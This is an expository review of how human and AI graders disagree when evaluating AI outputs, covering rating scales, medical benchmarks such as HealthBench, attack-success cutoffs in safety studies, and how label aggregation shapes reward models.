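If people struggle to judge amounts, shorter scales should produce better agreement than longer ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Six AI judges scored the same items. The table shows intraclass correlations for all items together. The published human figures appear to be for the 12 students' average scores, so the second column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of one student's scores.

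| Scale | Mean of 12 people | One person (estimate) | Mean of people and mean of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best in every column, but the 0-to-100 scale was close behind and beat 0 to 10, which one would not expect if finer distinctions caused the trouble. The best scale also varied by task. Agreement between people and AI judges was highest with 0 to 5 on TruthfulQA (0.565, against 0.404 with 0 to 10) and ToxiGen (0.862, against 0.832). It was highest with 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and with 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be chance.

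The subject had a much larger effect than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, the same conversion gives a single-person reliability of about 0.63 for toxicity and 0.38 for truthfulness.

The experiment can't show whether graders should use fewer grades, because everyone could give fractions on all three scales. Someone using the 0-to-5 scale could choose 2.5 or 3.7, so the scales differed more in their numbers than in how finely people could grade. The experiment also had no yes/no scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated computer-generated text more consistently on fine or continuous scales than on coarse or yes/no ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if graded scales were the problem.

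### Narrow questions

Replacing an overall score with a rubric of yes/no criteria removes the scale, but it also replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. Any gain in agreement could come from the narrower questions alone.

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, studied narrow questions that were still scored on a graded scale. Trainee doctors played patients in video consultations with physicians and AI systems, then rated each consultation. They used a scale of 1 to 5 for general questions, such as how clearly the doctor explained things. They also scored items written for the particular case from 0 to 2, with a description of what counted as absent, partial or complete. In a case of back pain, for example, a doctor should ask about warning signs such as fever and drug injection.

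For ten of the cases, two trainees played the same patient, and the researchers measured how similarly the trainees' scores ranked the physicians and two of the AI systems. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 across the seven areas with case-specific items and from −0.06 to 0.86 for the general questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that the narrower items were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. Since the narrow items allowed partial credit, this is evidence for asking specific questions rather than for requiring yes/no answers.

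The general questions support the same conclusion, because agreement varied widely even though all of them used the same five-point scale. Agreement was high on whether the doctor had asked about family history (0.86) and past medical history (0.73), low on whether the explanation was clear (0.14), and absent on whether the doctor had dealt with the patient's concerns (−0.06). The trainees could use a 1-to-5 scale fairly consistently when they were rating something concrete, such as whether the doctor had asked a particular question.

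Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The study combined several scores in each area with case-specific items, and totals are usually more reliable than single ratings. The two trainees also took part in separate consultations, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in how the doctor or AI system performed.

Automated evaluators show a similar pattern. Mu compared six of them with human labels on two sets of replies to harmful requests. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each on five levels, was the most accurate. It matched the human majority on 92.3% of the JailbreakQR replies, with partial successes counted as successes. StrongREJECT, which also combines graded scores for separate parts of the judgment, came next with 89.5%. JailbreakRadar, which requires a reply to meet three yes/no criteria, matched the human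 labels noticeably less often. JADES had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same researchers developed both, but it also did best on the other dataset.

### Examples and expanded wording

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of criteria affected agreement between experts and AI judges. In one comparison, adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro-F1 by 0.012 to 0.028 with two grades and by 0.025 to 0.036 with three. The examples may have helped a little more with three grades because they gave the judge some idea of what full credit required, but the differences are small.

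In the other comparison, a language model rewrote each criterion, adding qualifiers and examples. Agreement fell sharply, as the table shows for the three systems whose reports the judges graded.

| Wording of the criteria | Macro-F1, two grades | Macro-F1, three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts, no examples | 0.70–0.73 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Written by experts, with examples | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
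| Expanded by a language model | 0.51–0.56 | 0.37–0.42 |

With the expanded wording, the AI judges did little better than random guessing. The best two-grade score, corrected for guessing, fell from 0.52 to 0.13. Adding a middle grade had lowered it only to 0.35, so in this study changing the wording lowered the score more than changing the scale did.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The experts had probably graded with the original wording, and if so, they and the AI judges were applying different criteria. The result is a reason not to assume that an automatically expanded rubric still measures the same thing. It does not show how well people would agree if they all used the longer version.

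AI-written criteria can be better than this. Hasanbeig and colleagues built a system that drafts a rubric, applies it to attempts at the task and revises criteria that are unfair, incomplete or ambiguous. An AI judge using these rubrics passed 29.5% of incorrect spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% when it used rubrics that a model had written from only the task and the original workbook. A program identified the incorrect spreadsheets by comparing cells with a reference solution, so the test did not involve human graders. The system also had access to the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook. Revising a rubric after a single attempt did not change the grading, so much of the improvement probably came from this extra information and a better initial prompt.

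### Cutoffs and attack success rates

Many safety studies use a cutoff to turn graded scores into an attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported one. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The others mostly took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator.

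The choice of cutoff can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model gives full help with 10% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, while another gives only partial help, with 30% of them. If any help counts, the second model looks three times as dangerous as the first. If only full help counts, the second model scores zero and looks safer. Yes/no grading still requires a cutoff, but it is set by whoever writes the question or, if the question is vague, by each grader. Graded scores at least let readers apply a different cutoff later.

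Wan and colleagues measured the effect of the cutoff on 1,040 real replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3. An AI judge had scored the replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The stricter cutoff also lowered kappa between the judge and a human annotator from 0.65 to 0.31. The cutoff hardly mattered for another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, because nearly all of its scores were close to one end of the scale.

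They also applied eight evaluators from the reviewed papers to the same replies. Six showed almost no difference between the two models, and the other two showed differences in opposite directions.

| Who or what judged the replies | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

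A paper could have concluded that Llama-3 was the safer model if it used HarmBench, or the less safe one if it used OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference found with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Both evaluators give yes/no verdicts, so a graded scale did not cause the reversal. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the annotator considered harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these seem to have been refusals that mentioned something dangerous.

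One of the paper's authors produced the human labels, so they can't be used to measure agreement between people. The labels also required judgments of degree. For requests about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted a reply as harmful if it gave the steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the reply had to be plausible enough to cause harm.

All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful.

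## How much disagreement comes from the grader, the criterion and the case

The four views of disagreement lead to different predictions about where it will appear. If some graders are harsher than others, scores should differ between graders on nearly every reply. If graders make random slips, the differences should follow no pattern, and a grader who sees the same reply again should sometimes score it differently. Researchers can measure such sources separately using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores into parts.

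### Six sources of variation

Suppose several graders make yes/no judgments about whether chatbot replies meet certain criteria, and call one reply judged against one criterion a "case". The variance of the judgments is then the sum of six parts:

total variance = criterion + case + grader + (grader × criterion) + (grader × case) + moment

| Source | Example | Do graders disagree? |
|---|---|---|
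| Criterion | Most replies meet one criterion and few meet another | no |
| Case | One reply plainly tells the user to call an ambulance and another plainly doesn't | no |
| Grader | One grader is stricter about everything | yes |
| Grader × criterion | One grader counts "see a doctor soon" as an emergency referral and others don't | yes |
| Grader × case | One grader objects to a particular reply, and would do so again | yes |
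| Moment | A grader would answer differently on another day | yes |

If disagreement is mostly grader error, it should come from the moment of grading (slips) and from grader × criterion (misread rubrics), and training should reduce both. If graders differ in their values, grader × case should be large and should persist when they grade the same replies again. If many ratings don't reflect a stable judgment, the moment of grading should be the largest source of disagreement, even among attentive graders. If graded scales are the problem, the grader terms should be much larger on a 1-to-5 scale than with yes/no criteria for the same replies.

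Few studies can estimate all six parts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a simpler example with simulated data, in which three human graders each score 120 written requests once, from 0 to 5. The variance is 0.871 for differences between the requests, 0.145 for differences in the graders' strictness and 0.391 for everything else. One grader's reliability for ranking the requests is therefore 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. If the scores themselves matter, such as when there is a cutoff, strictness also counts as error, and reliability falls to 0.871/1.407 = 0.62.

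The 0.391 can't be divided further because each grader scored each request only once, so a grader's lasting opinion of a request is mixed with momentary ones. The physicians' judgments in HealthBench have the same limitation.

### Physician agreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the reply meets it. OpenAI also had physicians make these met/not-met judgments on a large set of replies, using 34 criteria that recur across conversations and carry no points in this set.

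Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

They also quote OpenAI's figure for agreement between physicians, which is 55% to 75%. This seems too low for plain percent agreement, since physicians disagreed on no more than 30% of cases in any of the seven groups of conversations. It is more likely macro-F1, which ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. The overall pass rate and disagreement rate imply a macro-F1 of about 0.69 between two physicians. GPT-4.1, used as an AI judge, scored 0.709 against the physicians.

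### The 81.8% residual

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8%, which left a residual of 81.8%. They call this residual "case-level" and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

However, the model has no term for the case, so the 81.8% residual includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement among physicians about them. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference goes into the residual even if every physician agrees about both.

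The published totals allow a rough separation. About 22% of pairs of physicians who graded the same case disagreed. Two physicians who answered at random, each marking 77% of cases as met, would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4%. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore

1 − 0.22/0.354 = 0.38

and the other 62% of the label variance is disagreement within cases. Subtracting the published shares for the physician and the criterion gives the last column of the table.

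| Source | Published model | With the case separated (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Case | no term | 22% |
| Physician's overall strictness | 2.4% | 2% |
| Physician × case, and moment | no term | 60% |
| Residual | 81.8% | none |

Disagreement is still the largest part, but it is much smaller than 81.8%. The criterion's 16% reflects only that some criteria are harder to meet than others, so it isn't disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether physicians disagreed, rather than whether the reply passed, the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

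Differences in the physicians' overall strictness account for only about 4% of the disagreement (2.4 out of 62), and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Both results suggest that the disagreement doesn't come mainly from a few unusually harsh or lenient graders. It could still come from slips that everyone makes, or from differences in values, which could make a physician harsher on some replies and more lenient on others.

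Lasting differences between physicians seem to matter more than the 2.4% implies. Borgohain and Mariathas report in their limitations that when they added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half and the residual stayed the same. If the lost half, about 8% of the variance, moved to the new term, then physicians' settled habits account for about a sixth of the disagreement. But physicians graded different cases, so some of that 8% may come from the cases they received.

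The residual disagreement could come from lasting differences between physicians or from momentary variation in a physician's judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. They suggest that momentary variation could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, citing research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The 20% to 40% range is a guess from a different task, and the HealthBench data are compatible with a much higher or lower figure.

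### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any of the 300 pairs of medical specialties. Physicians also did not disagree less when they seemed to be grading within their own specialty, which the researchers inferred from the cases each physician had graded. Criteria whose wording called for value judgments produced somewhat more disagreement, but that wording and two measures of length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

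The clearest result concerns uncertainty, which physicians had separately tagged in some conversations. The tags showed whether the user had left something out or been ambiguous, or whether medicine had no settled answer.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
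| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

This suggests that evaluators could reduce disagreement by writing more complete scenarios. A separate set of tags supports this. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context, compared with 25.8% of those that had enough. It also makes sense that medical uncertainty doesn't increase disagreement, since two physicians who don't know which treatment works best can still agree that a reply was right to call the evidence unclear.

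The comparison is limited, however, because its result probably comes only from conversations about hedging. The three categories have a combined disagreement rate of 19.2%, exactly the published rate for that group. If physicians applied different criteria to the three kinds of conversation, the criteria could also explain part of the gap, and the published regression doesn't adjust for them. An experiment that added the missing facts to half of the ambiguous conversations, and kept the same criteria, would show whether the gap remains.

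The uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, and Borgohain and Mariathas say that about 97% remains unexplained. But much of that could never be explained with only two graders per case, because two randomly chosen physicians agree half the time even when opinion is evenly divided. Given an overall disagreement rate of 22%, someone who knew exactly how divided physicians were about each case could explain at most about 36% of the variance in which cases split. The known predictors are weak even relative to that maximum.

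### Two other medical benchmarks

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark in which each medical case has its own 30 yes/no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians graded 11 models' replies to 250 cases, producing 82,500 matched decisions. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772.

In ClinConsensus, the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met. At those rates, a macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to about 77% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. Raw agreement in HealthBench was almost the same, at 78%, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38 because most replies passed. By the chance-corrected measure, disagreement makes up about 46% of the variance in ClinConsensus and 62% in HealthBench, even though physicians disagreed about equally often in both. The variance share therefore depends on the replies being graded as well as on the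 graders.

Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the reply, from a macro-F1 of 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues link low agreement to replies that are broadly plausible but leave an important point implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the idea that borderline cases cause disagreement. But the four models with the highest agreement also had the most physician annotators in the second group (21 to 31, compared with 4 to 12 for the others). One physician with unusual standards has more influence in a group of five than in a group of thirty, so the variation in agreement may partly come from the graders rather than the replies.

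A German study avoids this problem by having everyone grade the same items. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge five AI answers to each of 200 exam-style questions. The physicians saw a reference answer but had no joint training. Mean pairwise kappa was 0.612 for whether an answer was correct. When the same physicians rated the same questions as easy, medium or hard, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, but a gap this large suggests that agreement can depend more on what graders are asked to judge than on who they are. Difficulty also depends on what each physician knows, so the three-level scale may not be the cause of the lower agreement.

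### Causes of diverging preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read the disputed replies. They used HelpSteer2, with its excluded ratings restored, and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of replies in which four people compared each pair. They counted a pair as diverging when graders preferred different replies, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between graders was low, with quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

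Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | the prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
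| Style | complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | one reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false, broken or mistaken content | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The categories make this plausible, since people differ over how long an answer should be. But the researchers inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the graders. They also did not apply the categories to pairs on which graders agreed. Many pairs of AI replies differ in length, so finding a length difference in 38% of disputed pairs is weak evidence that length causes disagreement, unless such differences are less common in undisputed pairs. The list also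 has no category for graders who clicked the wrong button, because the replies would not reveal that mistake.

Even sorting the causes required judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, kappa for the full set of causes was just under 0.6.

Unclear prompts appear in about a fifth of diverging pairs in both datasets. This category is the most useful one to compare with HealthBench, where missing or ambiguous information went with more disagreement. The style categories matter less for rubric grading, because a physician deciding whether a reply recommends an ambulance can ignore its headings. Graders who are asked the broad question of which reply is better each decide how much style counts.

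### Judgments of harm

Raters seem to differ more in strictness when they judge harm than the HealthBench physicians did. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 101,286 safety ratings of the chatbot conversations in DICES. The published estimates from its basic model, which has separate terms for the rater and the conversation, imply that about 28% of the variance came from raters' overall strictness, 32% from the conversations and 40% from everything else. Strictness therefore made up about two-fifths of the disagreement (the variance not due to the conversations), compared with about 4% among the physicians.

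The two models use different scales, and the one Homan and colleagues used tends to give larger shares, but probably not ten times larger. Task design probably explains part of the gap. One "unsafe" answer decides the overall DICES rating, which magnifies small differences between raters, while HealthBench's physicians judged one criterion at a time. The physicians also shared a profession, whereas the DICES raters were deliberately varied. Raters can differ widely even when the groups they belong to do not, and in PluriHarms graders' traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings.

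Shared training does not guarantee similar standards either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI replies about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute calibration session. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 overall. It was lowest, at 0.087, for whether the reply was clear about its limits as an AI. On that scale, one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1, and the stricter one gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

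Interviews showed that the two psychiatrists applied different standards. The stricter one gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This is grader × criterion variation, and it was clearly stable. With a yes/no criterion such as "states that it is an AI", the two would probably have agreed about nearly every reply. They would still have disagreed about whether the statement is necessary, but the rubric's author would have settled that in advance.

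Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 on this scale as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative, and the small positive ICC suggests that this happened here. Their claim that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were high is better supported. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 points for replies about ADHD.

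The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to harm rubrics with narrow, factual criteria, such as whether a reply gives a working recipe. It is much less relevant to overall harm scores, where a grader's strictness seems to matter far more. The effect of missing context probably carries over to harm grading, because a grader who doesn't know who is asking, or why, has to guess at the danger.

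### A study that could separate the causes

To separate all six sources, every grader must judge every reply on every criterion, then repeat the judgments after enough time to forget the first answers. Forty graders judging 100 replies twice on five criteria would make 40,000 judgments, fewer than the physicians made for HealthBench. Randomly assigning half of the graders to yes/no criteria and half to five-point scales would also test whether the scale causes disagreement.

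The repeated judgments show how much of the disagreement is momentary. For yes/no labels, if graders' standards don't drift,

momentary share = how often graders contradict themselves / how often they contradict each other

HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other on about 22% of cases. If they also contradicted themselves on 20% when grading the same case again, about nine-tenths of the disagreement would be momentary, and averaging more ratings could reduce it. If they contradicted themselves on only 5%, more than three-quarters would be lasting, and averaging would hide a real difference of opinion. The share was about four-fifths for the disputed offensive-language texts that Abercrombie and colleagues had people label twice.

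Such a study needs many graders, however many replies it includes. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three annotators rate how well emojis from eight AI systems summed up the emotion in 290 sentences. In a standard test, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. When they treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population, none did, and leaving out one annotator could change which system came first. They calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough. Rating emojis is unusually subjective, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety ranking based on three experts.

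Repeated grading would not show whether a grader's scores vary from one moment to the next because of carelessness or because the grader has no real opinion. Researchers could test this by paying some graders to take more time and by offering an "I can't judge" option, which the physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues used more often on questions they found difficult. Repeated grading also would not show whether lasting differences between graders come from their values or from a misread criterion. Graders who misread it should change their scores once someone explains it, while the strict psychiatrist would presumably still want the reminder that the user is talking to an AI.

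## How disagreement and adjudication affect reward models trained on ratings

Developers train reward models on people's scores or choices, so they have to decide what to do when graders disagree. They can train on every grader's answer, on an average, on a majority vote, or only on items where graders agreed. These options produce different reward models from the same ratings, and the best one depends on why the graders disagreed.

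### Regression and Bradley–Terry models

A regression reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the score graders would give, for example from 0 to 4. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. For the harm scores in the earlier adjudication example (0, 0, 1, 4 and 4), the model would learn to predict their mean, 1.8. If the project kept only the three closest scores, it would learn to predict 0.33.

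A Bradley–Terry model learns from choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices should favour A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the model sees many similar pairs and a share p of the labels favour A, the loss is smallest when

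r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gap, called the margin, depends on how consistently the labels favour A, so anything that changes their consistency also changes the reward.

A Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change which answers the model predicts graders will prefer. This helps when graders differ in strictness, because a strict grader who compares two answers is equally strict about both. A regression model, by contrast, treats the strict grader's low scores as information about the answers.

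The drawback is that Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed meaning. In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, Wang and colleagues trained a model whose rewards ran from −33.5 to about 2.7. An answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse, so nobody could set a sensible harm cutoff on that scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used small reward models to pick the top 30% of answers across different prompts. A regression model's picks had human ratings 0.18 points higher than a Bradley–Terry model's on a 0-to-4 scale.

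### Random slips

Suppose 90% of graders truly prefer A, but random slips flip 20% of all labels. The share of labels favoring A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The model still gives A the higher reward. Random slips reverse this ranking only if they flip more than half of the labels.

Slips also make clear cases look less clear. Even if every grader prefers reply A to reply B, flipping 20% of the labels leaves only 80% for A, so the margin cannot exceed 1.39. Suppose A is safe and some graders reject B as dangerous. The margin is 1.39 if all of them reject B, only a little more than the 1.05 if 90% do. Without slips, the model would separate these two cases much more.

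Majority voting restores some of the lost margin. When 74% of individual labels favour A, majority votes of three graders favour it 83% of the time and give a margin of 1.60. Votes of five give 2.05, close to the true 2.20. Votes of seven give 2.44, which is too high because voting removes slips but also overrides the 10% of graders who really prefer B.

Slips affect regression models in a similar way. If 20% of scores are random numbers from 0 to 4, the model learns to predict 3.6 for an answer that deserves a 4 and 0.4 for one that deserves a 0. It still ranks the two answers correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.2.

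Training also combines many examples, so good labels can outweigh a bad one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured this on tasks with checkable answers, using the majority vote of a model's own answers as the label. In one model's first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 prompts. The combined update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other prompts. This is only an analogy for human graders, and the effect presumably depends on the errors not all being in the same direction, because more data reinforces an error that all graders share.

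### Divided opinion

Now suppose no grader makes a mistake, and 60% prefer A while 40% prefer B. The table shows the margin a Bradley–Terry model would learn from many such pairs.

| Labels used for training | Share favouring A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single graders' labels | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote of three | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 0.77 |
| Only pairs on which all three graders agree | 77% | 1.22 |
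| Only pairs on which all five graders agree | 88% | 2.03 |

The margin of 0.41 already describes these graders correctly. Each form of adjudication makes the model more confident than the graders are. Keeping only unanimous pairs has the largest effect, and with five graders it produces rewards that imply 88% of people prefer A.

A 60:40 split can also come from graders who all prefer A and whose labels are wrong 40% of the time. In that case, voting moves the margin in the right direction. Both situations produce the same vote counts, so a developer needs other evidence, such as repeated grading, to choose the right treatment.

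The next stage of training can magnify even a small margin. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal solution, this training multiplies the odds that the model gives A instead of B by e^(margin/β). *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses this relationship for DPO, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

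If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, a margin of 0.41 makes it give A 60% of the time, which matches the share of graders who prefer it. If β is 0.1, a value that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used in DPO training, the same margin makes it give A 98% of the time. The margin from majority votes of five raises this to more than 99.9%. A developer who trains on every grader's label may still get a model that almost never gives the answer 40% of graders prefer.

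### Reward models on divided pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from real disagreements between graders. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B using two datasets, MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2 with its excluded ratings restored. Some models learned from aggregated labels and others from every grader's label. They then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

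Aggregating the labels made the Bradley–Terry models more confident, as expected from the arithmetic. On MultiPref pairs where graders agreed, a model trained on aggregated labels assigned an average probability of 0.79 to the answer it scored higher, compared with 0.67 for one trained on every label. The difference was smaller on HelpSteer2 (0.75 compared with 0.72).

The models also gave quite different rewards to two answers when people disagreed about which was better. The table shows the average gap between the two predicted scores for a regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels.

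| Graders' opinion of the pair | Average gap in predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed about which was better | 1.22 |
| Included strong preferences for each answer | 1.34 |

Reward models scored pairs on which people held strong opposing preferences more like pairs with an agreed preference than like ties. Zhang and colleagues report the same general pattern even for models trained on every label. They conclude that standard reward models clearly favor one response where people are divided, and so train the final model to serve a single perspective.

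A gap of 1.34 can be correct. If two graders strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, the average does favour A, but the gap doesn't show that one grader disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify divided pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. The standard models scored 0.44 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, possibly because a small gap can also mean everyone finds the two answers equally good.

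### Distributional reward models

Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of opinions. Their mean–variance model predicts an average reward and a variance for each answer, which together give a bell curve for the difference between two answers' rewards. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the model so that the probability the curve gives each option matches the share of graders who chose it.

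Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, about 48% of graders would call the pair a tie, another 48% would slightly prefer A, and almost nobody would strongly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% would strongly prefer A and 16% would strongly prefer B. A standard reward model would give both pairs the same margin.

Their other model predicts the probability of each of the five HelpSteer2 scores. It treats an answer as divisive if the lowest and highest scores are both likely.

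| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Finding divided pairs, MultiPref | Finding divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean–variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean–variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.615 | 0.582 |
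| Probabilities of five scores | n/a | 0.659 | n/a | 0.648 |

Accuracy here means agreement with every grader's label, so no model could score 1 on pairs that graders disagree about. The new mean–variance model was as accurate as the standard ones and better at finding disagreement. The earlier method ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and it was much less accurate. Even the best detector would rank a pair that graders disagreed about above one they agreed on only 65% of the time. That is good enough to suggest pairs for people to check, but a filter based on it would discard many pairs that graders agreed on and miss many that they disagreed about.

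Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' prompts. Of the 50 most divisive prompts it found, 21 involved one model complying and another refusing, and the AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. A model that refuses whenever a substantial minority of people would consider a request unsafe would lose points on such prompts.

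The AI judge's results on MultiPref support the same conclusion. For potentially harmful prompts where graders disagreed and one answer complied while the other refused, the judge favoured the complying answer in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%.

### Soft labels

Developers can also keep disagreement in the data by training on soft labels, which record the share of graders who chose each option. For a pair that divides graders 60:40, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

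loss = −0.6 × ln P(A preferred) − 0.4 × ln P(B preferred)

This is the average of the losses for the individual labels, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41 whether the model is trained on soft labels or on every label.

Experiments with classifiers support this equivalence. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), classifiers trained on soft labels and classifiers trained on sampled individual labels had the same calibration error, 0.019, compared with 0.082 for those trained on majority-vote labels. When each item had only a few labels, the methods that used individual labels predicted the full distribution of opinion better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that soft labels reduced the divergence between predictions and graders' actual distribution by an average of 32% on three image and language datasets, while accuracy stayed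 the same or improved.

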